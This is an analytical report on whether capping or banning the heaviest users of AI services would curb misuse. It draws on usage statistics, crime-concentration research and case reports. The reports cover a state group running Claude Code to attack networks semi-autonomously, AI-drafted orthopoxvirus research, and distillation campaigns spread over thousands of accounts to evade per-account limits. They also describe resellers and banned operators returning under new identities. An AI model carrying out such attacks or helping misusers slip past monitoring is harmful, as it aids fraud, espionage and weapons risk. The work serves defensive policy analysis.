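If a > 1, users above x send (m/x)^(a−1) of all requests. They make up the top fraction p when (m/x)^a = p, so m/x = p^(1/a). Substituting this into the first expression gives the formula.

With a = 1.43, the top 10% of users send 50% of all requests and the top 1% send 25%. If the lightest users send 20 requests a month, the median user sends about 32 and the mean is 67. One user in ten sends more than 100, and one in a hundred sends more than 500.

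A cap at c requests takes away only what each user sends above c. The share of all use that it removes is:

share removed = (c/m)^(1−a) / a

The first part, (c/m)^(1−a), is the share of use that comes from people above the cap. A cap therefore removes 1/a as much use as banning those people would, or 70% as much when a = 1.43. The table compares a cap at the 90th percentile with three other policies, for this distribution and for an exponential one, in which very heavy users are much rarer.

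| Policy | Users affected | Use removed, Pareto | Use removed, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a random 10% of users | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cut everybody's use by 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Cap everybody at the 90th percentile | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Ban the top 10% by volume | 10% | 50% | 33% |

With the Pareto distribution, the cap removes over three times as much use as the 10% cut and affects only one user in ten, so here too it works like a targeted limit. With the exponential distribution, it removes only as much as the cut, because the tenth of users above the cap exceed it, on average, by the mean volume per user. The case for a cap therefore depends even more on a heavy tail than the case for bans does.

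A provider could also remove 35% of use by banning only the top 3% of users. Those people would lose all access, whereas under the cap the top 10% could still send 100 requests a month. Both policies select people by how much they use the system, so they prevent much harm only if heavier users tend to cause more harm.

### Where the tail ends

Real distributions often stop following a Pareto curve near the top. In the vehicle study, the top 10% of Rome's cars emitted 50.5% of the CO2, about what the curve with a = 1.43 gives. But the top 1% emitted only about 10%, while the same curve gives 25%. An exponent of 2 would match the share of the top 1% but give the top 10% only 32%.

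*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that some quantities follow a power law over part of their range and then fall off quickly. The curve that Böhm and colleagues fitted for Rome has this shape. Its exponent of 1.13 cannot be used as a in the top-share formula, because it is the exponent of the density, which corresponds to a + 1. Without the quick fall-off, a would be 0.13 and the mean would be infinite.

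Targeting only the very top is less worthwhile when the tail is shorter. On the Pareto curve, the average user in the top 1% sends 25 times the mean and the average user in the next 9% about 2.8 times. For Rome's cars the figures are 10 and 4.5, so a city has more reason to target the next 9% after the top 1%.

A short tail weakens caps more. The 9% of cars just below Rome's top 1% average 4.5 times the mean, so every car in the top 1% must emit at least that much. A cap at the 99th percentile would let each of them keep emitting at least 4.5 times the mean, so it would remove at most 5.5% of emissions, compared with 17.5% on the Pareto curve. Rate limits also shorten the tail for AI accounts.

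Measured top shares are also usually too low when the tail is very heavy. Taleb and Douady simulated a distribution with a = 1.1, in which the top 1% hold 66% of the total. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. Most samples miss the very largest values, and the few that include one do not raise the average enough to compensate, because a share can never exceed 100%.

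The bias is weak when the exponent a is near 2. But with a lower exponent, a growing AI service could appear to become more concentrated even if its users behaved as before. Taleb and Douady also show that averaging the top shares of several groups tends to give a lower figure than pooling their data. Separate reports from AI companies could therefore understate the concentration across the industry.

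The result also depends on the unit counted. In Rome and Florence, the top 10% of cars emitted only about half of the CO2, but the top 10% of roads received more than 90% of it. A ranking of AI accounts could likewise differ greatly from a ranking of the actors behind them.

### When heavy use and harm come apart

If harm per request is independent of volume, the heaviest users' expected share of harm equals their share of use. If the top 1% of users account for 25% of use, banning them removes 25% of the harm on average, even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100,000 users are fraudsters, and their volumes vary as everyone else's do. The 1,000 heaviest users will include about ten fraudsters. On average those ten commit a quarter of all the fraud, but the provider would have to ban about 990 other people to stop them by volume alone.

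If a user's total harm is unrelated to how much they use the model, banning the heaviest 1% of users removes only 1% of the harm, the same as banning 1% of users at random. This could happen if each harmful project needs only a few answers and the person behind it also uses the model for other things.

To cover the cases in between, suppose that a user's expected harm is proportional to v^g. With g = 1, sending four times as many requests means doing four times as much harm. With g = 0.5 it means doing twice as much, and with g = 0 it makes no difference. The top fraction p of users by volume then causes this share of the harm, as long as g is less than a:

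share of harm = p^(1 − g/a)

| Harm done by a user who sends four times as much | g | Ban top 1% | Ban top 10% | Cap at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over five times as much | 1.2 | 48% | 69% | 56% |
| Four times as much | 1 | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Twice as much | 0.5 | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| The same | 0 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Half as much | −0.5 | 0.2% | 4% | 1.5% |

The last three columns give the share of harm that each policy prevents when a = 1.43. A 10% cut for everybody prevents 10% of the harm in every row. The cap prevents more only if g is above about 0.43, even though it always removes 35% of use. The figures for the cap are optimistic, because somebody who needs only a few harmful answers would ask for those first and give up other requests.

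Vehicles' travel time tracked their estimated CO2 emissions much more closely in London than in Florence. Police misconduct is a closer comparison to AI misuse than vehicle emissions are. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) compared Chicago officers' predicted risk of misconduct with how active they were, measured by arrests, guns recovered and similar records. Many high-risk officers were very active, but most very active officers were not high-risk. The activity measures explained less than half of the variation in predicted risk.

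### Concentrated outcomes and concentrated risk

A provider that targets users by their past incidents rather than their volume could be misled, because incidents can be concentrated among a few people even if everybody is equally risky. Suppose 1,000 users have the same risk and ten incidents occur in a year. At most ten users, or 1%, caused all the harm, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

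Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, give the same example with ten homicides in a city of 1,000 street segments. They were testing the criminologist David Weisburd's finding that, in eight cities, the top 1% of street segments had about 25% of the crime and the top 5% had half. They point out that New York has about 300 homicides a year and 120,000 street segments, so even if no segment had more than one homicide, 0.25% of segments would account for every homicide.

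To find out how much concentration is due to chance, they scattered crimes over street segments at random and measured how concentrated the crimes were. With 1,000 crimes on 1,000 segments, 20% of the segments had half of the crimes. The crimes were spread nearly evenly only when there were about a million of them. They then compared real crimes in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia with random ones. Most types of crime were more concentrated than chance would explain, but sometimes much less than earlier research had suggested.

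Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, tested the usual measures of concentration on 10,000 simulated populations in which everybody had the same risk of becoming a victim. The rarer crime was, the larger the share that fell on the top 10% of victims, until they suffered all of it. The Gini coefficient also rose as crime fell, while a modified version of it fell. An AI provider that halved every user's risk of causing an incident could see the share caused by its top users rise, and wrongly conclude that the remaining problem lay with a few people.

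Incidents can look concentrated by chance even when everybody without one is left out. In the simulation with 1,000 random crimes on 1,000 segments, 34% of the segments that had any crime accounted for half of it. A provider that studied only accounts with known incidents could mistake chance for a real difference between accounts.

A better test for targeting is to rank users in one period and count their incidents in the next. Chalfin and colleagues discuss a version of this test by Hipp and Kim. Suppose ten streets each have one homicide a year. Last year's list of streets accounts for all of this year's homicides if the streets are the same, and for none if they are all different. Chalfin and colleagues object that this measures persistence rather than concentration, but agree that it suits practical decisions about where to act. Twitter's supersharers were good targets by such a test,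 because the group stayed largely the same from month to month.

A short record can also hide real differences in risk. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 users pose any risk, and that they are equally risky. Ten incidents would still have a 63% chance of coming from ten different users, compared with 96% if all 1,000 were equally risky. Ten incidents from ten different users are therefore weak evidence that all users are equally risky.

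Police complaints show how far concentration can overstate what targeting would achieve. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, studied 11,283 Chicago officers over five years. The top 2% received 26.2% of the complaints about use of force. When the same number of complaints was assigned at random, the top 2% still received 18.3%, so some of the apparent "bad apples" may have been unlucky.

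They also tested whether early complaints could identify the officers who would cause trouble later. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by their complaints in the first 18 months, and simulated replacing the 10% with the most complaints with officers from the middle of the ranking. This would have reduced complaints about force over the next ten years by only 6%.

The reduction was small partly because the replacements would have received complaints too. An AI company does not have to replace a user it bans, so equally good predictions would achieve more. If the officers in the middle received an average number of complaints, removing the top 10% without replacing them would have prevented about 16% of complaints, compared with 10% if officers were removed at random.

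Stoddard and colleagues made better predictions by applying machine learning to more detailed records. The 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit on-duty misconduct. But the top 5% accounted for only about 22% of on-duty misconduct over two years, because there were few very risky officers and many slightly risky ones.

Targeting can still be worthwhile when it prevents only a small part of the harm. Stoddard and colleagues calculated that if training reduces misconduct by 20%, giving it to the officers with the most past complaints instead of to randomly chosen officers would benefit the public and save the city money. An American Economic Association research summary reports that Chicago could have saved over $6 million in lawsuit payouts from 2009 to 2014 by taking 120 officers, the worst 1% by civilian allegations, off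 regular contact with the public and replacing them with average officers.

### One event that outweighs the rest

Heavy users' share of past harm is least informative when a single event could do more harm than all the others together. Suppose ordinary misuse of a model costs $100 million a year, with the heaviest 10% of users causing half of it, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $1 billion a year, ten times that of ordinary misuse. Yet there is a 98% chance that 20 years of records would include no such disaster.

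The heaviest 10% of users account for less than 5% of the expected harm if only a light user would cause such a disaster, and more than 95% if only a heavy user would. Until a disaster is on record, their measured share is 50% in both cases.

For many heavy-tailed quantities, a very large total most likely comes from one very large part. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls this the principle of a single big jump. If AI misuse follows it, an exceptionally bad year would probably result from one event rather than from many users each doing somewhat more harm. A cap that reduced ordinary fraud by a third would then do little about the worst years, unless it happened to stop the event responsible.

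Deaths in pandemics are an extreme case. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined outbreaks from the past 2,500 years and concluded that the average death toll in such a record is "meaningless for inference". Wars may be similar. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports an exponent for the intensity of wars that corresponds to a = 0.8, and the theoretical mean is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. Any actual list of wars has an average, but a longer list may have a very different one. The top-share formula does not apply either, because the share of the top 1% approaches 100% as the list grows.

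Terrorist attacks have a heavy tail too. According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), existing models of terrorism, if adapted to predict the severity of attacks, would dramatically underestimate future casualties. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) cites a report for the US Department of Defense that put the chance of at least one attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 at 23% for the period from 1968 to 2006. On that estimate, the period would most likely have passed without such an attack, even though the risk was substantial.

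Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, point out that the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly regular pattern. They suggest that the probability of large attacks may therefore be estimated accurately from the frequency of much smaller ones.

The same method might work for AI-assisted cyberattacks, if small and large ones follow a common pattern. There is much less reason to think that the number of AI-assisted scams could predict the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. Even with an accurate estimate of how often disasters happen, a provider would still need another way to decide which users to watch.

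## Whether AI misuse is concentrated, and whether heavy use reveals it

The harm a provider can prevent by restricting its heaviest users depends on what share of it they cause, which the calculations above had to assume. Since 2025, companies and researchers have published detailed figures on ordinary use, and most show a heavy tail. Figures on harm are scarce, and the largest study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

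### Who the heaviest users are

*ServeGen* (2025) ranked the clients of a commercial model service by number of requests. A client could be one person or an application, such as a chatbot. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, ranked individual users of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. Viberank's *State of AI coding spend* (2026) ranked developers who chose to publish their usage on a leaderboard, so it leaves out most casual users. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, gives figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

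| Group | Heaviest users | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,412 clients of one model service | Top 29, or 1.2% | 90% of requests |
| Cursor users | Top 10% | Nearly two thirds of tokens |
| 792 developers on the leaderboard | Top 10% | 51% of use, by value |
| The same developers | Top 1% | 14% of use, by value |
| About 40 million Anthropic customers | Some 11,900, or 0.03% | 74% of revenue |

Use is most concentrated where a single customer can be a whole company. In *ServeGen*, the 29 heaviest clients sent, on average, about 740 times as many requests as the other clients. At Cursor, the average user in the top tenth used about 18 times as many tokens as the average user in the other nine tenths.

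The top 10% of developers on the leaderboard have about the share expected from the Pareto curve used earlier, but the top 1% have 14% instead of the expected 25%. Rome's cars showed a similar shortfall. The developers' shortfall may reflect a limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise, but the top 1% here is eight people, too few for a reliable figure.

Many of AI companies' largest customers sell software. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article about the company's prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers supplied 12% each in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Among customers of the expenses company Ramp, the median spends $136 a year per employee on AI and one at the 99th percentile spends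 almost $90,000, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Many of the biggest spenders are start-ups whose own products run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

The heaviest individual users are often programmers running several agents at once. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 40% had started a new agent while at least two others were running, compared with 3% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a user in the top 1% on Cursor produces as much code as about 45 median developers. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API traffic it sampled, and another Anthropic study found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

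Heavy users of ordinary chatbots also seem to have more work to do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Those who used it on more days wrote more complex messages and used it for more professional tasks. Individual habits hardly changed, and people who became heavy users differed from other users from their earliest conversations. A personal account whose pattern of use changes abruptly may therefore deserve more attention than one that has always been busy.

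Some heavy accounts are harder to interpret. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Most users sent relatively few requests to a small number of models, while a small minority sent many requests to many models. The paper suggests that this minority may consist of automated applications, agents, programs that choose between models, or proxy services that pass on other people's requests. A company that legitimately routes its customers' requests could look much like a reseller serving people whom the provider has banned.

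The prospectus also gives a rough idea of how much heavy use breaks the rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that is right, more than nine tenths of the spending by the 11,900 largest customers came from customers who followed the rules, even if all the violators were in that group. But the estimate doesn't measure harm, since a customer can break commercial terms without hurting anyone outside the company, and a dangerous user may pay very little.

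### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the full analysis of the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over one year. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common use was writing malicious software, found in 560 of the accounts.

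Each actor's risk score, out of 100, is the sum of ratings for how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how serious the actual or potential impact was. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted partial evidence to count. For example, a defender would want to know about a beginner who accidentally creates a program that can spread between computers, even though the beginner has no harmful intent.

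The mean score was 46.8. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the researchers also saw more people with low or moderate skills using models inside networks they had broken into, which a much smaller group had done before. If this change is real, a larger share of the attackers Anthropic catches are now involved in serious cyber misuse, and a provider has less reason to look for a few exceptional ones.

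But the scores cannot show whether a few actors cause most of the damage. Because the mean score is 46.8 and the maximum is 100, nobody can score more than about 2.1 times the average. The top 1% therefore cannot have more than about 2.1% of all the points, even if they caused nearly all the damage.

Adding the ratings also understates large differences. Suppose one actor rates 10 on each of three factors and another rates 1 on each. Their sums are 30 and 3, but their products are 1,000 and 1. The damage from fraud is closer to the product, because it equals the number of people reached, times the share who fall for it, times the average loss. The researchers designed the additive score for deciding which cases to examine first, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how unequal the damage is.

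The sample also leaves out the harmless customers who make up most of a provider's business and the attackers Anthropic failed to catch, who may include the most capable. Even a perfect measure of damage would show only how damage was distributed among the banned accounts that left enough evidence.

A provider could provide better evidence by publishing the estimated losses or number of victims for each account, including accounts with none. No provider appears to have done so. Neither the study nor the collection of cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 includes these totals.

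Those cases do show how much single operations can differ. One person in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, and Anthropic found that the tweets reached no real people. Criminals who broke into a software company took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. Still, the range makes it plausible that harm has a heavy tail.

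### Ordinary-looking attackers

The study of banned accounts also tested whether attackers who used more techniques were more dangerous. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores.

Technical skill was about as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Scores also did not differ measurably between people using the chat app, the API and Claude Code.

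None of these figures measures volume directly, since someone can send 10,000 requests about one technique or a handful about each of 20. Guru and colleagues do not report how many messages or tokens each account used, and they have no ordinary accounts for comparison, so their results cannot show whether heavy users are more likely than light users to be attackers. Anthropic could test this by comparing the volumes of banned accounts with those of similar customers in good standing.

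What people did with the model was more informative. The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, had a mean score of 56.4. No other technique predicted risk nearly as well. The difference is partly due to the scoring, which gives particular weight to lateral movement and similar activities. The difference is also less than ten points on a 100-point scale, so a provider that watched only for lateral movement would miss many other dangerous actors.

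GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored espionage group, would have been hard to pick out by the number of techniques it used. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and had the highest score of any actor, the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors used at least as many and several low-risk actors used more.

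GTG-1002 organized the work differently, connecting Claude Code to freely available network security testing programs so that the model could run them itself. Claude then carried out successive stages of the attacks, stole passwords and decided what to do next, and people stepped in only at a few important moments. An agent that works this way probably makes many requests, but so does a programmer's agent that writes code, runs it and corrects the errors.

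Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". They are referring to the type and number of techniques, not to token use. Anthropic has responded with two approaches that depend on what an account does. It is looking for the techniques that go with high scores, and it is developing ways to detect attacks that an agent carries out in many steps.

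### Two million messages and an hour's work

Two of the September cases show that the number of messages can have little to do with the danger. In one, the Chinese studio with the fake dating profiles had Claude write its 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about two every second. Claude was behind about three quarters of the profiles on the studio's apps, and the studio recruited people to make the video calls that Claude could not.

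Users of these apps got a limited number of messages and paid for more with coins they bought in the app, so the studio could make more money by keeping conversations going. If Claude had written half as many messages, the studio would probably have deceived fewer people or taken less money from each.

In the other case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the main hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses and the statistical plans. The project aimed to identify viral genes that disable part of the immune response, and to confirm that deleting one of them made the virus less harmful to mice. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that response. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work because its stated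 aim was to weaken the virus.

The account behind the application was heavily used, but only because it belonged to the reseller described earlier. An investigator who noticed the traffic would have had reason to suspect resale, but no particular reason to suspect virus research.

Another biologist, who worked outside the United States, used Claude much more and probably got less help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people known to have caught them, but do not yet spread easily between people. The classifiers limited the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

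Ranking the two biology projects by number of messages, without considering which model wrote them, would therefore have been misleading. Both projects are examples of risk, but neither is known to have hurt anyone, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The dating apps, by contrast, deceived real customers.

Even the dating apps might not stand out to a provider that counted tokens. If each message took 2,000 tokens, the apps used about 340 million tokens a day. The developers on Viberank's leaderboard averaged roughly 86 million on each day they coded, so four of them would have used as much as the apps did. Programming agents reach such totals largely by reading code. About 90% of the tokens used at Cursor are input, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

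Counting messages would make the dating apps stand out far more, if the count covered all their accounts. Nixon and colleagues found prompts ranging from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, so users who send the same number of requests can differ a thousandfold in tokens. A provider looking for heavy users would have to choose its measure based on the kind of misuse it wants to find.

### Harms that grow with use and harms that do not

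Anthropic's cases can be sorted by how much more harm each actor could have done with more use of the model:

| Kind of misuse | Example | How harm depends on volume |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving many people | The dating apps | Grows roughly in proportion |
| Surveillance by processing data | An Iranian unit's analysis of 155,216 tweets | Grows with the number of people covered |
| Breaking into networks | Theft from a software company's customers | Depends more on the target |
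| Building a tool | Mali's surveillance system | Stops depending on it once the tool works |
| Getting expert help with a weapon | The orthopoxvirus application, if someone misused the research | Depends very little on it |

Illicit distillation belongs near the top of the table, and so do influence operations, but only if people see what they publish. The tweets in Kenya would have done no more harm if the author had produced ten times as many and still reached nobody.

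Heavy use is only a partial sign of break-ins. Agents need many steps to search a network, but a short attack on the right company can do great damage. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In about 34 hours, another attacker breached a software supplier and copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 organizations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attack of the same length on a company that held no customer data would have harmed far fewer people.

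The system in Mali shows why a provider may act too late even when a project involves heavy use. The subscriber used Claude in place of a team of engineers, and much of that work would have looked like ordinary programming. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further design work, but the surveillance could continue because the finished system runs on its owner's computers with other AI models.

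The earlier model's exponent g, which measures how fast harm rises with use, describes this difference. For mass deception, g may be close to 1, in which case banning the heaviest 1% of users would prevent about a quarter of the harm. For expert help with weapons, g may be close to 0, and the same ban would then prevent almost none. Nobody has measured g for AI, so these values are guesses based on how each kind of misuse works.

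Even where harm requires high volume, high volume alone is weak evidence of harm. Suppose one account in 1,000 runs a mass fraud, and all of these accounts are among the heaviest 1%. Nine in ten accounts in that 1% would still be harmless. A reviewer would need other information to tell them apart, such as thousands of dating profiles sharing an instruction never to admit that they were automated.

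Light use doesn't rule out the misuse at the bottom of the table either, so a provider has to search for it in other ways. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Searching by institution finds light users as easily as heavy ones, if Anthropic can tell where they work. Trusted access programmes ask applicants for that information in advance.

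### Whether heavy computation would stand out

Some misuse might be detectable from the computing power it uses. A model can often do better on a task with more computation, for example by trying many solutions and checking each one. Someone searching a large body of code for security flaws could use a lot of computing power. A cloud company renting out the computers could look for unusual bursts of activity without reading any prompts.

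In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that this approach would work. They are unsure whether such misuse needs enough computation to be "exceptional enough to stand out to a cloud provider", and whether it would continue to need that much.

Figures on ordinary use support their doubt. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly downloadable model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. An attacker who increased token use by a similar factor would be hard to notice among Cursor's customers, where the top tenth use about 18 times as many tokens as everyone else. Defenders also search code for flaws, so even an extreme burst of use could come from a security company protecting its clients.

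The paper therefore suggests combining signals. If a classifier detected possibly dangerous content just as a customer's computing use jumped, the cloud company might be justified in inspecting selected records. It would not need to if it had checked the customer's identity and the activity fitted the customer's known business. The jump would help the company decide which warnings to follow up, but would not be enough by itself to justify restricting anyone.

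Combining signals is hardest when a customer rents computers and runs a downloaded model on them. The cloud company may see how much computation the customer uses but not what the model writes. According to Goemans and colleagues, checking the content might require advances in confidential computing, which hides data from the owner of the machines processing it. Until then, cloud companies may have to rely on volume for these customers, even though it is least informative about them.

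## Whether accounts can be tied to the people behind them

One person or organization can have thousands of accounts on an AI service, so a provider that counts requests per account can overlook a very heavy user.

Suppose 100,000 customers have one account each and together send 4 million requests a day, while one other actor sends 1 million. If that actor uses a single account, it ranks first with 20% of all traffic, and a cap of 1,000 requests a day per account would cut its use by 99.9%. If it spreads the same requests over 10,000 accounts, each sends only 100 a day. The cap would then have no effect, and a ban on the heaviest 1% of accounts would miss the actor altogether as long as at least 1,100 ordinary customers send more than 100 requests a day. To halve the actor's use, the provider would have to lower the cap to 50 a day, which would also restrict many ordinary customers.

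A cap on each actor would avoid this problem, much as a driving ban on each household would have stopped people in Mexico City from using a second car to get around the ban. But the provider would have to know which accounts belong to the same actor, and the main attraction of a cap was that it worked without knowing who the user was.

### Distillation campaigns, account by account

Illicit distillation is a useful test because it takes a great many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The average account had about 670 exchanges, or about seven a day if the campaigns lasted three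 months.

The campaigns Anthropic described in September were larger. The company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about 1.6 million a day. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarizes a letter to US senators that gives an earlier count of Alibaba's traffic.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Daily average per account |
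|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 45 days | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

All four companies were heavy users, but most of these averages would not make an account stand out. On the model-hosting platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, users averaged about 19,400 requests each, or 53 a day if the data cover a full year. A few automated customers raise that mean, so an account with 26 requests a day may still be busier than most, though it is far from the top 1%.

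The accounts Zhipu used, and Alibaba's at the peak, were much busier. Even so, 860 requests a day is one every 100 seconds, which a programmer running several agents could match. Anthropic's lowest standard API tier lets a customer send that many in under a minute.

Alibaba's two averages differ by a factor of 33. A threshold low enough to catch its accounts in the spring would also have flagged many ordinary customers, while one set for the peak would have missed all the spring accounts.

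The averages count only the traffic that Anthropic attributed to each campaign. The same accounts may also have carried other requests, which would make them busier than the table shows. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

That network also shows that a moderate cap would have achieved little. With a limit of 1,000 requests a week per account, Alibaba would have needed about 21,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up its peak rate. Running that many is harder and more expensive, but at least one reseller had already done it.

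The campaigns looked abnormal only when Anthropic examined many accounts together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone could send that prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much less likely to be innocent.

### Many people behind one account

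A provider can also make the opposite mistake and treat several people who share an account as one person. The poxvirus grant application came through the account of a reseller with more than a dozen customers, so a ban on that account also cut off people who had nothing to do with viruses. Those customers may have been breaking Anthropic's rules on resale, but a provider that judged them by the application would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

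Sometimes the person who wrote a request does not know which company's model answered it. DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's model, Kimi, to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. An investigator who looked only at the account might have blamed Moonshot for the surveillance, or the customer for the distillation.

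A distiller may not need an account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own resale service, which Anthropic believes existed to collect such conversations. Martindale (2026) argues in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that purchases of third-party conversations are harder to prevent. The people whose conversations SenseTime bought could all have been light users with ordinary reasons to use Claude.

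Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the account belongs to the victim rather than the person using it. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only other people's API keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack further organizations. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

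A thief who uses a stolen key appears in the provider's records as the legitimate customer. The thief's traffic is mixed with the customer's, and the account may have a long, clean history and a high spending cap. Checking the owner's identity would not expose the thief, since the owner would pass. Banning the account stops the attack but also punishes the victim. It is better to contact the customer and replace the key, but someone first has to notice that some of the traffic is unusual for that customer.

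### Identifiers for the users of a product

Honest developers can help a provider tell their users apart by attaching the safety identifiers described earlier to their requests. Without these identifiers, a tutoring app with 10,000 students looks like one customer, and a provider that wants to stop one student may have to suspend the whole app.

If a developer's organization repeatedly sends high-risk biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organization's access to the model. When the requests carry identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole organization, and it may first delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks. For suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI can also limit access for a single identifier when the customer has zero data retention.

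Anthropic likewise leaves the choice to developers and says that identifiers let it locate violations more precisely. It also suggests that developers require people to sign up before using Claude, and that developers themselves warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders.

An identifier distinguishes users only as well as the developer does. For visitors who have not signed in, Vercel tells developers to send a session ID, so the same person may have a new identifier on the next visit. If two developers scramble their internal user numbers, somebody who uses both products will appear as two unrelated people. A dishonest reseller also has no reason to report its customers accurately. Identifiers are therefore most useful when developers want to cooperate, and much less useful against the networks behind distillation.

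Mistaken blocks are also hard to undo. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a student blocked by mistake would need the developer's help to get back in, though this is still much better than suspending the whole class.

### Where people go after a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, but they planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

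The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through other companies' services.

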